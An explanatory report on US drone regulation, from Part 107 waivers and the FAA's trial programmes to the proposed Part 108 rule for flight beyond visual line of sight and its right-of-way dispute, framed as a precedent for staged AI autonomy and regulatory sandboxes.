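# FAA drone rules (Part 107, BVLOS waivers and Part 108) as a model for staged AI autonomy

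## Part 107 and its waivers: permission to fly within sight, 2012–2021

Part 107 is the US regulation for drones under 55 pounds flown for work, research and other non-recreational purposes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, issued it in 2016 with narrow limits and a procedure for giving individual operators permission to exceed them. It interests people who think about AI autonomy because the FAA first let machines act under close human supervision, then had to decide what evidence would justify loosening that supervision.

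### Before the rule: permission case by case

The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the notice that published and explained Part 107, states that by default a civil aircraft in the United States must be registered and have an airworthiness certificate, and its pilot must have a pilot's certificate. The National Transportation Safety Board had confirmed in *Administrator v. Pirker* (2014) that a drone is an aircraft for these purposes.

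As a result, someone who wanted to earn money taking photographs from a drone needed a commercial pilot's certificate, which took 250 hours of flight time, much of it spent learning to fly an aeroplane from the cockpit. Since 1968 the FAA has also required everyone operating an aircraft to keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". It read this as a duty to look out from inside the moving aircraft, which drone pilots on the ground could not do, however many hours they had flown.

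In 2012, Congress passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which ordered the government to plan for drones in the national airspace and to write rules for small ones. Section 333 required the Secretary of Transportation to decide, before the larger plan was complete, whether some drones could already fly safely. The Secretary had to consider their size, weight, speed and capability, how near they came to airports and populated areas, and whether they stayed within sight. Section 333 also let the government drop the requirement for an airworthiness certificate, which the Act's ordinary rulemaking route did not allow.

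While drafting a general rule, the FAA used Section 333 to issue thousands of exemptions, each relieving a particular operator of rules written for crewed aircraft. It also authorized some non-recreational drones in other ways, such as through special airworthiness certificates. The exemptions covered flights within the pilot's sight, similar to those that Part 107 made routine when it took effect on 29 August 2016. From that date, anyone 16 or over could qualify to fly by passing a written test and a security check, which the FAA estimated would cost $150 in total, and the drone needed no airworthiness certificate.

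### What each limit is for

The FAA reasoned that a drone weighing under 55 pounds can do far less damage than a typical light aircraft, which weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds. But taking the pilot out of the aircraft creates two new dangers. The pilot may not see another aircraft in time to avoid it, and the radio link to the drone may fail, leaving nobody in control. Most of the limits in the 2016 rule address one of these two dangers.

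| Limit | What the 2016 rule allowed | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds at take-off, cargo included | Harm to people and property on the ground |
| Height | 400 feet above the ground, or within 400 feet of a structure | Straying into the paths of crewed aircraft |
| Speed | 100 miles per hour | Loss of control: a faster drone goes further and hits harder |
| Sight | Pilot able to see the drone with unaided eyes throughout | Mid-air collision |
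| Weather and light | Three miles' visibility; daylight, or twilight with lights | Spotting other aircraft too late |
| Number of drones | One per pilot at a time | Loss of control |
| People below | No flight over bystanders in the open | A falling drone |
| Airspace | Air traffic control's permission near many airports | Conflict with airport traffic |

Visual line of sight, the fourth of these, serves the same purpose as the cockpit window in a crewed aircraft. Under eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the current official online text, the pilot must be able to see the drone with no aid other than glasses or contact lenses. The same rule applies to the visual observer, if the pilot uses one to help watch the drone or the airspace around it. They need to know where the drone is and which way it is heading, scan the sky for other traffic, and be sure the drone endangers nobody. An observer may do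 the actual watching but does not extend the range, because the pilot must still be close enough to see the drone.

A drone pilot must watch for other aircraft and always give way to them. The FAA put the whole burden of avoiding a collision on the drone pilot because it judged that a person on the ground will notice a large, noisy helicopter well before the helicopter's crew could pick out a small drone. When an aircraft appears, the pilot must move the drone until it is "well clear", meaning far enough away not to be a hazard. In practice, the rule confines a flight to a circle of roughly one mile around the pilot.

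Several companies told the FAA that a camera on the drone could see as well as the human eye. The agency disagreed. A narrow lens, covering about 30 degrees horizontally and 10 degrees vertically, cuts out the peripheral vision people use to notice movement. A wide lens spreads the same pixels over more sky, so another aircraft must be closer before it shows up on the screen. The FAA also said it had no validated data on what camera performance would be good enough. It therefore allowed onboard cameras but did not count them towards the line-of-sight requirement.

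These limits allow a drone to fly a programmed route by itself, but the rule makes one named person, the remote pilot in command, responsible for the flight. That person must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules, because avoiding a collision depends on the pilot seeing the other aircraft and the drone following the pilot's commands. In 2016 the FAA considered technology for sensing and avoiding other aircraft to be in its infancy, so an automated drone could hold its course perfectly and still fail to detect a crop-sprayer crossing its path. Automation can also help the pilot keep control. For flights with a learner at the controls, the FAA accepted a system that lets the supervising pilot immediately make the drone hover or fly home.

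### How a waiver works

The FAA knew that these limits would be too strict for some flights. Amazon and farm groups complained that a cautious first rule would delay the benefits of flying beyond sight, while a coalition of airline pilots' associations objected to setting a lower level of safety "in the name of expedience". The agency issued a rule allowing the lowest-risk flights and added waivers for the rest. A waiver lets one operator depart from a specific rule, on stated conditions, after showing that the flight can be safe. The FAA said it included waivers because new technology might arrive faster than new rules, and because some places are safer than the conditions a national rule has to cover.

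An applicant first works out which rule the planned flight would break. eCFR's *§ 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver* (2016) has ten entries, including line of sight, the use of observers, one drone per pilot, flight over people, giving way, and the limits on height and speed. The list omits the pilot's certificate, the ban on hazardous cargo, and the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the drone. A company can therefore ask to fly out of sight, or to have one pilot fly twenty drones, but not to fly with nobody able to intervene.

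The applicant must then make a safety case. The legal test in eCFR's *§ 107.200 Waiver policy and requirements* is whether the FAA finds that the operation "can safely be conducted" under the terms of the waiver, and the applicant has to supply a complete description and a justification. Under the guidance in FAA's *Part 107 Waivers*, updated in June 2026, applicants answer questions about where the drone will fly, how high, and over what sort of area; what keeps it inside that area and what stops it if it leaves; and how the operator trains the crew and checks their competence. The applicant must identify both the hazards and the remedies, and the FAA disapproves an application that leaves them out. The FAA expects more evidence for a busy city than for empty country.

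The FAA aims to decide on waiver applications within 90 days. If it asks for more information and gets no reply within 30 days, it cancels the application. If it approves a waiver, it can add limitations, and the holder must follow all of them. Breaking a condition can count as violating the waived rule, since the waiver covers only flights that meet its conditions.

About the end of a waiver the general regulation is thin: section 107.200 sets no standard lifetime and no procedure for withdrawal. Waivers do expire, and the FAA drops expired ones from its public list. It has also ended a whole class of them by regulation, as it did with the old night-flight waivers in 2021. Withdrawal in a single case can be messy. GAO's *Drones* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes an operator with a waiver to fly a large drone beyond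 visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA later told the operator to stop using that drone for the operation and to apply again by another route, and a day afterwards told it not to bother, because a different FAA office would refuse. The drone had then been on the ground for months. (A drone that size may have fallen outside Part 107, but the offices involved were the same agency's.)

### Why parcels needed another route

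The FAA cannot grant a line-of-sight waiver for carrying other people's property for pay, however safe the flight is. This restriction comes from transport law more than from the risk of collision. By statute, a business that carries goods by air for the public is generally an air carrier, and air carriers need separate economic and safety approvals. The FAA first proposed to ban all paid carriage under Part 107. Commenters reasonably objected that payment does not make a parcel more dangerous.

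The final rule gave them part of what they wanted. Paid carriage became legal if the flight stayed within one state and within sight, since a service confined to a one-mile circle is hardly an airline. That argument fails for flights beyond sight, and the FAA ruled out waivers for paid carriage there. Delivery companies instead had to get an air carrier certificate under Part 135, a set of rules for crewed aircraft, and exemptions from the requirements that make no sense for drones, such as carrying the flight manual on board. GAO reported that by September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests for certificates and had certified four companies: Wing, UPS Flight Forward, Amazon and Zipline.

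### A power-line inspection, worked through

Drones inspecting power lines don't carry anyone else's goods, so these flights can go through the waiver process. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association had asked the FAA for a simpler, general permission to fly along its members' power-line corridors. The FAA left each operator to make its own case, saying that safety depends on a flight's conditions, not its purpose, and that it had too little data to identify protections common to all flights in an industry.

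In a hypothetical case, a utility wants to inspect eight miles of line across farmland with a drone that takes off from one end. The pilot will not see the drone for most of the flight, so the utility needs a waiver of the line-of-sight rule.

The main hazard is a low-flying crewed aircraft, perhaps a crop-sprayer, crossing the line where the pilot cannot see it. The utility proposes to station observers along the route to watch every stretch of sky, and to keep the drone low and close to the wires, where crewed aircraft have most reason not to fly. If any observer radios a warning, the pilot brings the drone down. Observers are needed because a geofence, a software boundary that holds the drone inside the corridor, does not detect other aircraft, and a receiver that picks up transponder signals misses aircraft without transponders. If the observers watch only the sky and not the drone, the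 utility must also request a waiver of the observer rules.

If satisfied, the FAA would turn the proposal into conditions. The drone would have to stay within the corridor and below a maximum height, and the crew would have to include a minimum number of observers, check the radio before launch, and land the drone if contact failed. The FAA would handle a second hazard, loss of the control link, in the same way. The utility would programme the drone to fly back along the corridor or land at a chosen spot, and the waiver would require the crew to test that function before each flight and keep people away from the spot.

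The example also shows why such waivers were hard to use, since paying people to stand in fields along eight miles removes much of the benefit of flying beyond sight. The cheaper solution is detect and avoid, the technology and procedures that replace the pilot's eyes in keeping a drone clear of other aircraft. But GAO found that industry had no agreed standard for it, and that the FAA was still working out how to evaluate it in an application.

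### What happened to the applications

While the rule was a draft, the firm NetMoby warned that waiver requests could immediately overwhelm the FAA, and urged it to set specific standards for them in advance. The FAA declined because it wanted to be able to consider safety measures that nobody had invented yet.

According to GAO, the FAA received 17,098 requests for Part 107 waivers in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. It fully approved 3,492, about one in five, partially approved 97, and denied 10,712. The other 2,797 were withdrawn or cancelled. Excluding those, the FAA fully approved roughly a quarter of the requests.

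These numbers cover every kind of waiver. Pilot Institute's *Part 107 Waivers* (2024), a tally by a drone-training company, puts the total granted by January 2020 at about 3,600, more than 95% of them for night flight. The one-in-five figure therefore doesn't show the odds of getting permission to fly beyond sight, which could have been better or much worse.

The FAA attributed the many denials to poor applications. Its officials told GAO that most of the refused applicants had not given complete information. FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis*, a page for applicants dated July 2022, described many applications as "two sentences or less", which is too little to assess an operation like the power-line flight above.

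Applicants blamed the FAA. Of the 15 industry stakeholders GAO interviewed, nine said the agency had not made clear how to satisfy its requirements, and ten said they had received conflicting information or opinions from different offices. One office told a stakeholder that its waiver would be approved, and another said it would not. Another stakeholder said companies had to propose safety measures by trial and error to find out what the FAA would accept, which made it hard to justify spending more on drones. GAO reviewed the guidance and found that it called for measures to prevent collisions but gave no examples of any the FAA would accept.

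Both accounts are probably right, but about different applicants. GAO picked its 15 stakeholders largely from participants in the FAA's trial programmes and advisory committees, who are not the applicants who send in two sentences. Careless applications may well explain most of the denials, but not why experienced companies got contradictory answers. The FAA responded that it was still working out how to assess new kinds of operation, that the law limited how far it could standardise exceptions, and that proving safety is the applicant's job. All of that may be true, but applicants still had to guess at a standard the agency had not finished writing.

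The follow-up to GAO's *Drones* (2023), with entries up to March 2026, records that the FAA had produced a video and a list of guiding questions for applicants. But the FAA had not explained how its offices divide the work of reviewing a request, and GAO kept that recommendation open. FAA officials said their work on flight beyond sight had gone into drafting a general rule instead.

In May 2024, according to Pilot Institute, the FAA's public list held 575 waivers granted since 2020. About half (284) waived the line-of-sight rule, and another 145 let one pilot fly several drones at once. The list shows more waivers granted each year, from 14 in 2020 to 207 in 2023, but it omits expired waivers, so it undercounts the early years and overstates the growth.

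The FAA handles requests to enter controlled airspace near airports very differently from waiver requests, which staff still review one at a time. It publishes maps of the heights at which drones may fly, and a computer system checks each request against the map and approves it within seconds. This is possible because the agency has already done the safety analysis for the map, once for all users. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing on the paperwork its rules create, counts 561,351 Part 107 respondents using the system in fiscal 2025.

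### From common waivers to general permission

The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) amended Part 107 so that operators could fly at night, and over people in many cases, without applying for a waiver. These had been the most common waivers, and according to the FAA's *Operations Over People General Overview*, typical operations would no longer need individual ones. The FAA issued the rule in January 2021, and it took effect on 21 April.

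For night flight, two standard conditions replaced the individual safety case. The pilot must have passed a test or completed training that includes night operations, and the drone must carry a flashing anti-collision light visible for three miles. For flight over people, the rule created four categories of drone, each with its own requirements. In two of them, someone must have formally declared to the FAA that the drone meets the safety standard. Flights outside these conditions still need a waiver. The old night waivers ended on 17 May 2021, so their holders had to move to the general conditions.

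It is unclear whether the FAA learned from its waivers as it had planned, although granting thousands of supervised exceptions before writing a rule looks like staged permission working as intended. In 2016 the FAA said that it would compare the safety measures in its waivers with accident and incident reports and use the results in later rules. Officials told GAO that they had based the 2021 rule on lessons from earlier waivers, but they could not produce documents showing which lessons, or how the drafters had used them. The waiver database had no searchable field for identifying the more complex operations. The FAA adopted a formal procedure for learning lessons in April 2024, but in March 2026 GAO found that it still did not analyse its waiver reviews for lessons.

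Night flight was also an easier case than BVLOS flight, because a light and some training deal with most of the risk that darkness adds, and the pilot can still see the drone. The 2021 rule kept the line-of-sight requirement, so anyone who wanted to fly BVLOS still had to apply for individual permission while the FAA considered a general rule.

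## Replacing waivers with a general rule: the BVLOS committee and Part 108, 2021–2026

GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for BVLOS flight by December 2025. The FAA had forecast a US commercial fleet of over one million drones by then. The comparison is rough, since one waiver can cover several drones and many drones never need to fly beyond the pilot's sight. But it shows why the FAA wanted a general rule, because its staff were still judging BVLOS flights one operator at a time.

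### Why individual approval did not scale

The lack of a common safety standard was a bigger problem than the staff time needed to review each safety case. The FAA's BVLOS committee, an advisory group that met in 2021 and 2022, described this in its *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022). Most aviation rules assume a pilot on board, and nobody had set a safety target for aircraft without one, so FAA staff had to refer each new question of risk to senior officials. This made decisions slow and inconsistent. Companies did not know how safe they had to be, which discouraged investment.

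Waivers also suited companies badly. The trade news site DRONELIFE points out that each waiver had to be in one person's name, so that person carried the responsibility and liability for a company's operation. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, complains more broadly in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the patchwork of waivers and exemptions allowed inventive uses but kept them small.

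### The BVLOS committee

The FAA chartered the committee in June 2021 and gave it six months, later extended to nine. More than 90 people took part, including voting members, alternates, observers and government partners. They came from drone and technology companies, traditional aviation associations, infrastructure owners, universities, standards bodies, privacy groups, and state, local and tribal governments.

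The committee's task covered inspecting long structures such as power lines, gathering data from the air, delivering small parcels, and doing farm work, including crop-spraying. It excluded carrying passengers. Under its charter, the committee also had to consider highly automated drones, whose operator defines the mission and starts the flight but "has no access to flight controls". Part 107 does not allow such flights, even by waiver.

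The committee's final report of March 2022 made more than 70 recommendations (NBAA, 2022). The most basic was that the FAA should set one acceptable level of risk for every kind of BVLOS flight, so that a parcel delivery and a pipeline inspection over the same ground would have to meet the same standard. Operators could use numbers, a qualitative argument, or both to show that they met it.

To set the acceptable level of risk, the committee wanted the FAA to count harm to people, not damage to drones. A drone with nobody aboard that crashes in an empty field costs its owner money but injures no one. The committee also wanted the FAA to give credit for dangers that drones remove, such as when a drone inspects a tower that a worker would otherwise have to climb. This makes sense for society as a whole, but the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the new risk. For example, total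 risk could fall while the risk to crop-sprayer pilots rises.

The committee proposed general permission for drones up to a ceiling based on kinetic energy, which largely determines how much damage a collision does. The ceiling was 800,000 foot-pounds, about the energy of a 1,320-pound light-sport aeroplane at 135 miles per hour. That is more than 40 times the energy of a drone at the Part 107 limits of 55 pounds and 100 miles per hour, which has about 18,000 foot-pounds.

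The committee proposed that pilots still be qualified, by taking a written test for a new BVLOS rating. Most companies that had one person supervising several drones would also need their own certificate. Training would depend on how automated the drone was. The committee also asked the FAA to use these recommendations as a guide for waivers while it wrote the rule.

The committee's most disputed proposal was about right of way, which determines which of two aircraft must move when their paths cross. Under Part 107, a drone gives way to all other aircraft. The committee wanted drones to have priority over all crewed aircraft within 100 feet of a structure. Elsewhere below 400 feet, drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, and those that did not would give way to drones. Crewed aircraft could broadcast with ADS-B Out, the standard equipment, or with a simpler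 beacon.

The committee's chairs wrote that a majority of voting members supported the recommendations, including those on right of way and acceptable risk. They acknowledged that some members thought the new rules too broad and disruptive. FAA's *Appendix F Combined Voting Ballots* (2022) includes both partial and outright objections. Albert Glenn, for example, accepted the report except for some parts, including the target levels of safety and the comparison with light-sport aircraft. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, objected to the right-of-way proposal. AOPA (2025) says it called the committee's recommendations "radical" and the committee's reliance on position broadcasts unsafe.

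The chairs answered such criticism by pointing out that flights under Part 107 and two older sets of rules had caused no deaths and one serious injury. That safety record is reassuring about drones as they were flown then, mostly in sight or under individually negotiated conditions. It provides little evidence about the right-of-way proposal, because the small drones in that record had been giving way to crewed aircraft, not the other way round.

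### What the FAA proposed in 2025

The FAA (2025) published its proposed rule on 7 August 2025. Its main component, Part 108, would let approved operators fly drones beyond their visual line of sight at low altitude without a waiver. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) gives the limits as an altitude of 400 feet above the ground and a drone weight of 1,320 pounds, including the load.

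A waiver applicant had to make the whole safety case alone. Part 108 would divide that case among the drone's manufacturer, the company flying it, and a provider of traffic data, with the FAA setting the terms for each.

Under the proposal described in FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, a drone's manufacturer would test it against industry-written standards accepted by the FAA, determine its operating limits, and declare that it complied. The drone would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The FAA would accept each design once, and every buyer could rely on that acceptance. The proposal restricts this process to drones made in the United States or in countries with a suitable airworthiness agreement. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments, notes that no such agreement yet exists for drones, and that manufacturers and public safety agencies said the restriction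 would exclude most drones now in use.

The company would be responsible for the flights and would operate under either a permit or a certificate. Permits are for lower-risk work and come in eight categories, including parcel delivery, farming, aerial surveying and public-service work. A parcel delivery permit would allow up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds loaded. A surveying permit would allow 25, at up to 110 pounds each. A company that wanted to fly more or heavier delivery drones, or to fly over denser areas, would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight. According to *Part 108*, by the software company AirData, a certificate also requires a safety management system, a formal procedure for finding and correcting hazards.

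The FAA would identify dense areas using LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that divides the country into small cells. The proposal sorts areas into five categories, and permit holders could fly only in the first three. Category 5, the densest, covers everything within half a mile of a cell with at least 2,500 people, typically a big-city centre. As with its maps for flying near airports, the FAA would do part of the risk analysis once for all operators.

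The third party is an automated data service provider, which the FAA would certify under a companion rule, Part 146. It would keep drones apart by comparing operators' planned flights. In an analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association stresses that this is "strictly a drone-to-drone service" and does not work with the technology that air traffic controllers use.

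### From a pilot to a company

The largest departure from Part 107 is that no individual would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA's reason, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), is that certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation". The FAA expects these drones to fly themselves, with little or no involvement from the person supervising them, so a piloting test would measure the wrong skill. On this point the FAA went further than its committee, which had wanted a new rating for pilots.

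Part 108 would replace the remote pilot in command with two roles. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's flights. Flight coordinators would monitor the drones, several at a time if the system allows it, and step in when necessary. But the company would be the responsible party. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes this as a shift of responsibility for compliance from the FAA to operators.

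A good argument for this change is that when one person watches 20 automated drones, safety depends mostly on software, maintenance and route choices made before takeoff, which the company, not the flight coordinator, controls. But the FAA would be relying on manufacturers' declarations and companies' internal procedures, and it would see less of each operation than it did through a waiver application.

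### A delivery company, worked through

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to use 40 drones, each weighing 30 pounds, to deliver prescriptions to a small town and the farms around it. Under the older system, it would need an air carrier certificate and a set of exemptions.

Under Part 108, the company would first buy a drone model whose manufacturer's declaration the FAA has already accepted. It would not have to prove again that the drone holds its course or lands safely when it loses its radio link. It would check its delivery area against the population map and, finding no dense districts, apply for a parcel-delivery permit. Its fleet fits within the cap. It would appoint an operations supervisor, train its flight coordinators, and meet the security requirements of the Transportation Security Administration, which proposed its own matching changes.

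On an ordinary day, the company's system sends a planned route to the data provider, which finds that a surveying drone will cross it. The system changes the route or the time, and the company's drone takes off. On the way, it picks up the ADS-B signal of an ambulance helicopter and moves aside. A coordinator sees this on a screen and does not need to intervene.

A few minutes later, a crop-sprayer without ADS-B Out pulls up from a field into the drone's path. The drone receives no signal and flies on. The proposal would allow this because the crop-sprayer's pilot must give way in this situation.

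If the chain later opens a branch in a city centre, it will need a certificate, as its permit will not be enough. Over a Category 5 area, its drones will also have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The proposal therefore requires this detection equipment where the most people are on the ground, but not over farmland, where crop-spraying aircraft fly.

### The dispute over who gives way

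The FAA did not adopt the committee's right-of-way proposal unchanged, but kept its central idea. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice published in January, summarises the rule. A Part 108 drone would have right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone must give way if the crewed aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device;
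- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled zones around busier airports;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- is over a Category 5 area.

The first exception encourages pilots to broadcast their position by ADS-B, since doing so keeps their priority over drones, which they may otherwise lose. A drone can receive ADS-B signals with a small, light receiver, but needs cameras, microphones or radar to detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The FAA had considered requiring every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast, but proposed this incentive instead because of what a requirement would cost owners.

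Pilots' groups objected at once. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA filed its comments with a coalition representing firefighting, farming and medical pilots, as well as balloonists and parachutists. They pointed out that under the existing right-of-way rules, the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way to the less manoeuvrable one. In much of low-altitude airspace, the proposal would instead base priority on the equipment an aircraft carries.

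A more practical objection is that crewed pilots may be unable to find the drones they must give way to. The FAA accepted in 2016 that a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit. It also won't appear on a cockpit display of ADS-B traffic. According to GAO, FAA rules generally prevent small drones from using ADS-B Out, partly because so many of them could saturate the frequencies. The drones would carry lights and broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but that signal mainly helps people on the ground to identify them. Nothing in the 2025 proposal seems to solve this problem.

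Supporters of wider broadcasting instead wanted every crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry a beacon, so that drones could avoid all of them and pilots would never need to spot a drone. Some commenters called mandatory beacons the only workable protection against collisions, and many were interested in portable devices cheaper than ADS-B Out. A smaller group replied that drones are new to the airspace, so their operators should pay for equipment that detects all aircraft. Other commenters said that such equipment was prohibitively expensive and had not proved its value. The FAA noted that the smaller group had not addressed the practical problems others raised.

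Even if ADS-B Out were mandatory, a drone that relied only on broadcasts would miss some aircraft. Many gliders and balloons have no electrical system to power the equipment, although a portable beacon might work for them. The FAA can let aircraft on sensitive government missions stop broadcasting, and a 2018 law bars it from requiring the equipment on some military aircraft.

The two sides also disagree about how many crewed aircraft fly this low. The committee argued that drones would use airspace without significant numbers of private aircraft. AOPA says the FAA has misunderstood how many aeroplanes and helicopters work at low altitude. Neither side gives a count of the aircraft that matter most, those that fly below 400 feet and do not broadcast. Aircraft that do not broadcast are also the hardest to count from electronic records.

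The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal by October 2025, and more than half discussed right of way. The Federal Register's online record shows over a million comments, which is probably a counting error. On 6 January 2026 the agency held two listening sessions with manufacturers and industry associations and heard much the same range of views. On 28 January it reopened public comment on the right-of-way provisions for 14 days.

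In the notice, the FAA asked seven questions, mostly about the alternative beacons. It asked whether any existing device could meet its proposed rule, how soon one could reach the US market, and whether it could warn the pilot when it stopped working. These are surprisingly basic questions to ask nearly six months after publishing a proposal that depends on the answers. Pilots who cannot fit ADS-B Out could keep right of way by carrying a beacon, but that option is of little use until the FAA approves one they can buy.

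### GAO's warning about detect and avoid

GAO published *Transforming Aviation* a week before the reopened comment period closed. For the report, GAO interviewed drone companies, pilots' groups, equipment makers and researchers about how drones detect other aircraft, and examined the waivers the FAA had granted. The FAA had approved each of the main technologies, including cameras, acoustic sensors and radar, for at least one operator. Most BVLOS waivers, however, relied on ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts.

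This limits what the FAA can learn from its waivers about the right-of-way dispute. The waivers provide the most evidence about avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position, and everyone already agrees that drones should give way to those. General aviation groups told GAO that the safest option today would be ADS-B In plus a second sensor to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Other stakeholders warned that more equipment makes a drone heavier, which creates other risks.

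The FAA's long-term answer is a new technology that would let drones and other aircraft send each other their positions. GAO found that the agency had not assigned responsibilities for this work or set technical milestones. It recommended that the FAA do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress has asked for an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027, so the general rule may well take effect before the FAA has a plan for the technology that would settle the rule's most disputed provision.

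### A late rule, with waivers still in use

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress had ordered the FAA to write the rule. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the Act gave the agency four months to publish a proposal, until September 2024, but the FAA took until August 2025. A final rule was due 16 months after the proposal, on 7 December 2026.

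President Trump tried to speed up the rulemaking with Executive Order 14307 of June 2025, which set a 240-day target for the final rule. That period ended at the start of February 2026 if counted from the order, or on 2 April if counted from the proposal, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) does. The FAA missed both dates and was still collecting comments on the first. The final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline. Its text is not public, so the right-of-way provision may have changed.

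Meanwhile, operators still depend on individual permission, and the FAA keeps revising how it grants it. In April 2026 it opened a waiver route under Section 927 of the 2024 Act, which extended its special authority for certain drones. Under Section 908 of the same Act, the agency must judge Part 107 waivers by risk and performance, stop relying on open-ended questions, and use machine learning to help draw on data from earlier applications. The FAA now also uses AI in reviewing applications, which could shorten the wait and make answers more uniform. But earlier decisions are an awkward guide because different FAA offices had given applicants contradictory information, and even a faster review needs a clear standard.

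According to Pilot Institute, the proposed rule would end BVLOS waivers under Part 107 and move commercial delivery to other rules. Companies that built their business on a waiver would then have to qualify again under Part 108. AUVSI supports the proposal but has asked the FAA for a clear transition for these companies, Inside Unmanned Systems reports in *AUVSI Issues Initial Analysis of FAA's Part 108 BVLOS NPRM*. Holders of night-flight waivers went through a similar change in 2021, but they only had to take some training and fit a light. A BVLOS operator might need a different drone, new staff roles and a contract with a data provider that the FAA has yet to certify.

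## Drone trials as a precedent for AI regulatory waivers, 2017–2026

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 10 September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), why regulatory sandboxes would help AI. These sandboxes relax rules for chosen participants for a limited time so that regulators can learn from the results, and Cruz was about to introduce a bill to create them. Kratsios replied that the first Trump administration had set up "sandboxes for drone operations" and that, because of that programme, "we have been able to get the necessary data" for a new BVLOS rule (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). The Libertas Institute, a think tank in Utah, had earlier argued for copying the FAA's waivers.

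Kratsios got two details wrong. President Trump started the drone programme with a memorandum, not an executive order, and the BVLOS rule that Kratsios called "just promulgated" was a five-week-old proposal. These errors matter less than the causal claim that the trials supplied the data needed for the rule.

### The Integration Pilot Program

The trials began with the Integration Pilot Program, which ran from October 2017 to October 2020. According to the FAA's *IPP Final Report* (2021), the agency chose ten state, local and tribal governments to work with drone companies. One of the ten, a mosquito-control district in Florida, dropped out for lack of money.

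"Sandbox" is a slightly generous name for the FAA's drone trials, because the agency wrote no separate rules for participants. They still needed the same waivers, exemptions or air carrier certificates as other operators. They got closer contact with FAA staff, and the agency received reports on their flights. The FAA called this approach "operations first", meaning it would approve particular flights and later use what it learned from them to write general rules.

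Participants made more than 21,000 flights without injuring anyone or damaging property. About 15,000 were for parcel delivery, including training flights and empty return trips. At a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina, drones cut the average time to deliver a medical specimen from an hour to three minutes. Police in Chula Vista, California, made 3,900 drone flights in response to emergency calls and found 986 times that they did not need to send a patrol.

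The inspection flights more closely tested what a BVLOS rule would have to cover. A team in Alaska used ground radar and onboard sensors to watch for other aircraft along five miles of the trans-Alaska pipeline. A team inspecting power lines in Kansas flew more than 150 miles with an ADS-B receiver and an onboard detection system. But no participant found a comprehensive way to fly BVLOS, because the detection equipment cost too much to use at scale.

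That was a useful negative result. The FAA also tried out a new procedure for assessing drone risks, issued the first two air carrier certificates for drone delivery, and concluded that parachutes meeting an agreed standard could protect people below. It also concluded that it had to tell waiver applicants plainly what safety it expected of them. Two years later, companies complained to GAO that these expectations were unclear.

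Auditors were less satisfied. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2022) credited the FAA with progress but reported that weak planning, problems with data requirements and poor coordination between FAA offices had held the programme back. It could not tell when BVLOS flight would become economically viable nationwide. GAO had already found a similar problem in an older programme, the FAA's drone test sites. It reported that the FAA was collecting data there to support its decisions but had "not fully leveraged" the data and had no plan for analysing them.

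### BEYOND

The FAA launched a successor, BEYOND, the day after the pilot programme ended. BEYOND had eight lead participants, and its stated aim was to move from waivers to established rules. The first phase lasted until 2024, and Congress extended the programme to 2029.

FedEx's work at Memphis airport, listed in the FAA's *BEYOND*, is a good example of the FAA widening permission in steps. In March 2022 FedEx received a waiver to fly BVLOS at a site away from the airport, with visual observers. By October it was flying on airport property, still with observers. It applied in April 2023 to fly without them and made its first such flight at the airport that August. In October 2023 the FAA extended the permission to flights over people and moving vehicles. Each step removed one protection or added one hazard, so FedEx and the FAA could see how the operation performed before changing anything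 else.

Nearly all of BEYOND's BVLOS flights had observers watching the sky along the route. McNabb (2025), in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, reports the results of the inspector general's second audit, published in June 2025. Operators had flown fewer than 763 of the programme's more than 44,000 BVLOS flights without an observer, or about 2%. In two other FAA partnership programmes, operators had flown none of the 85,753 flights without an observer.

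Sources differ on the totals for BEYOND's first phase. The FAA now gives 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them BVLOS, while the auditors worked with about 66,000 and 44,000. The most likely explanation is that the auditors took their figures before the phase ended. If so, the count of 763 flights without observers belongs with the smaller total, and the final number may be somewhat higher.

The FAA set six operational targets for BEYOND, and participants met only one. Another required eight BVLOS flights in a month without an observer, and more in later months. Three of the eight participants partly met it. Four said the targets did not suit the operations they had proposed, and all of them blamed technical obstacles and the lack of a traffic management system for drones. Timing probably mattered too, because several permissions to fly without observers arrived only in 2023 or 2024, too late to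 produce many flights.

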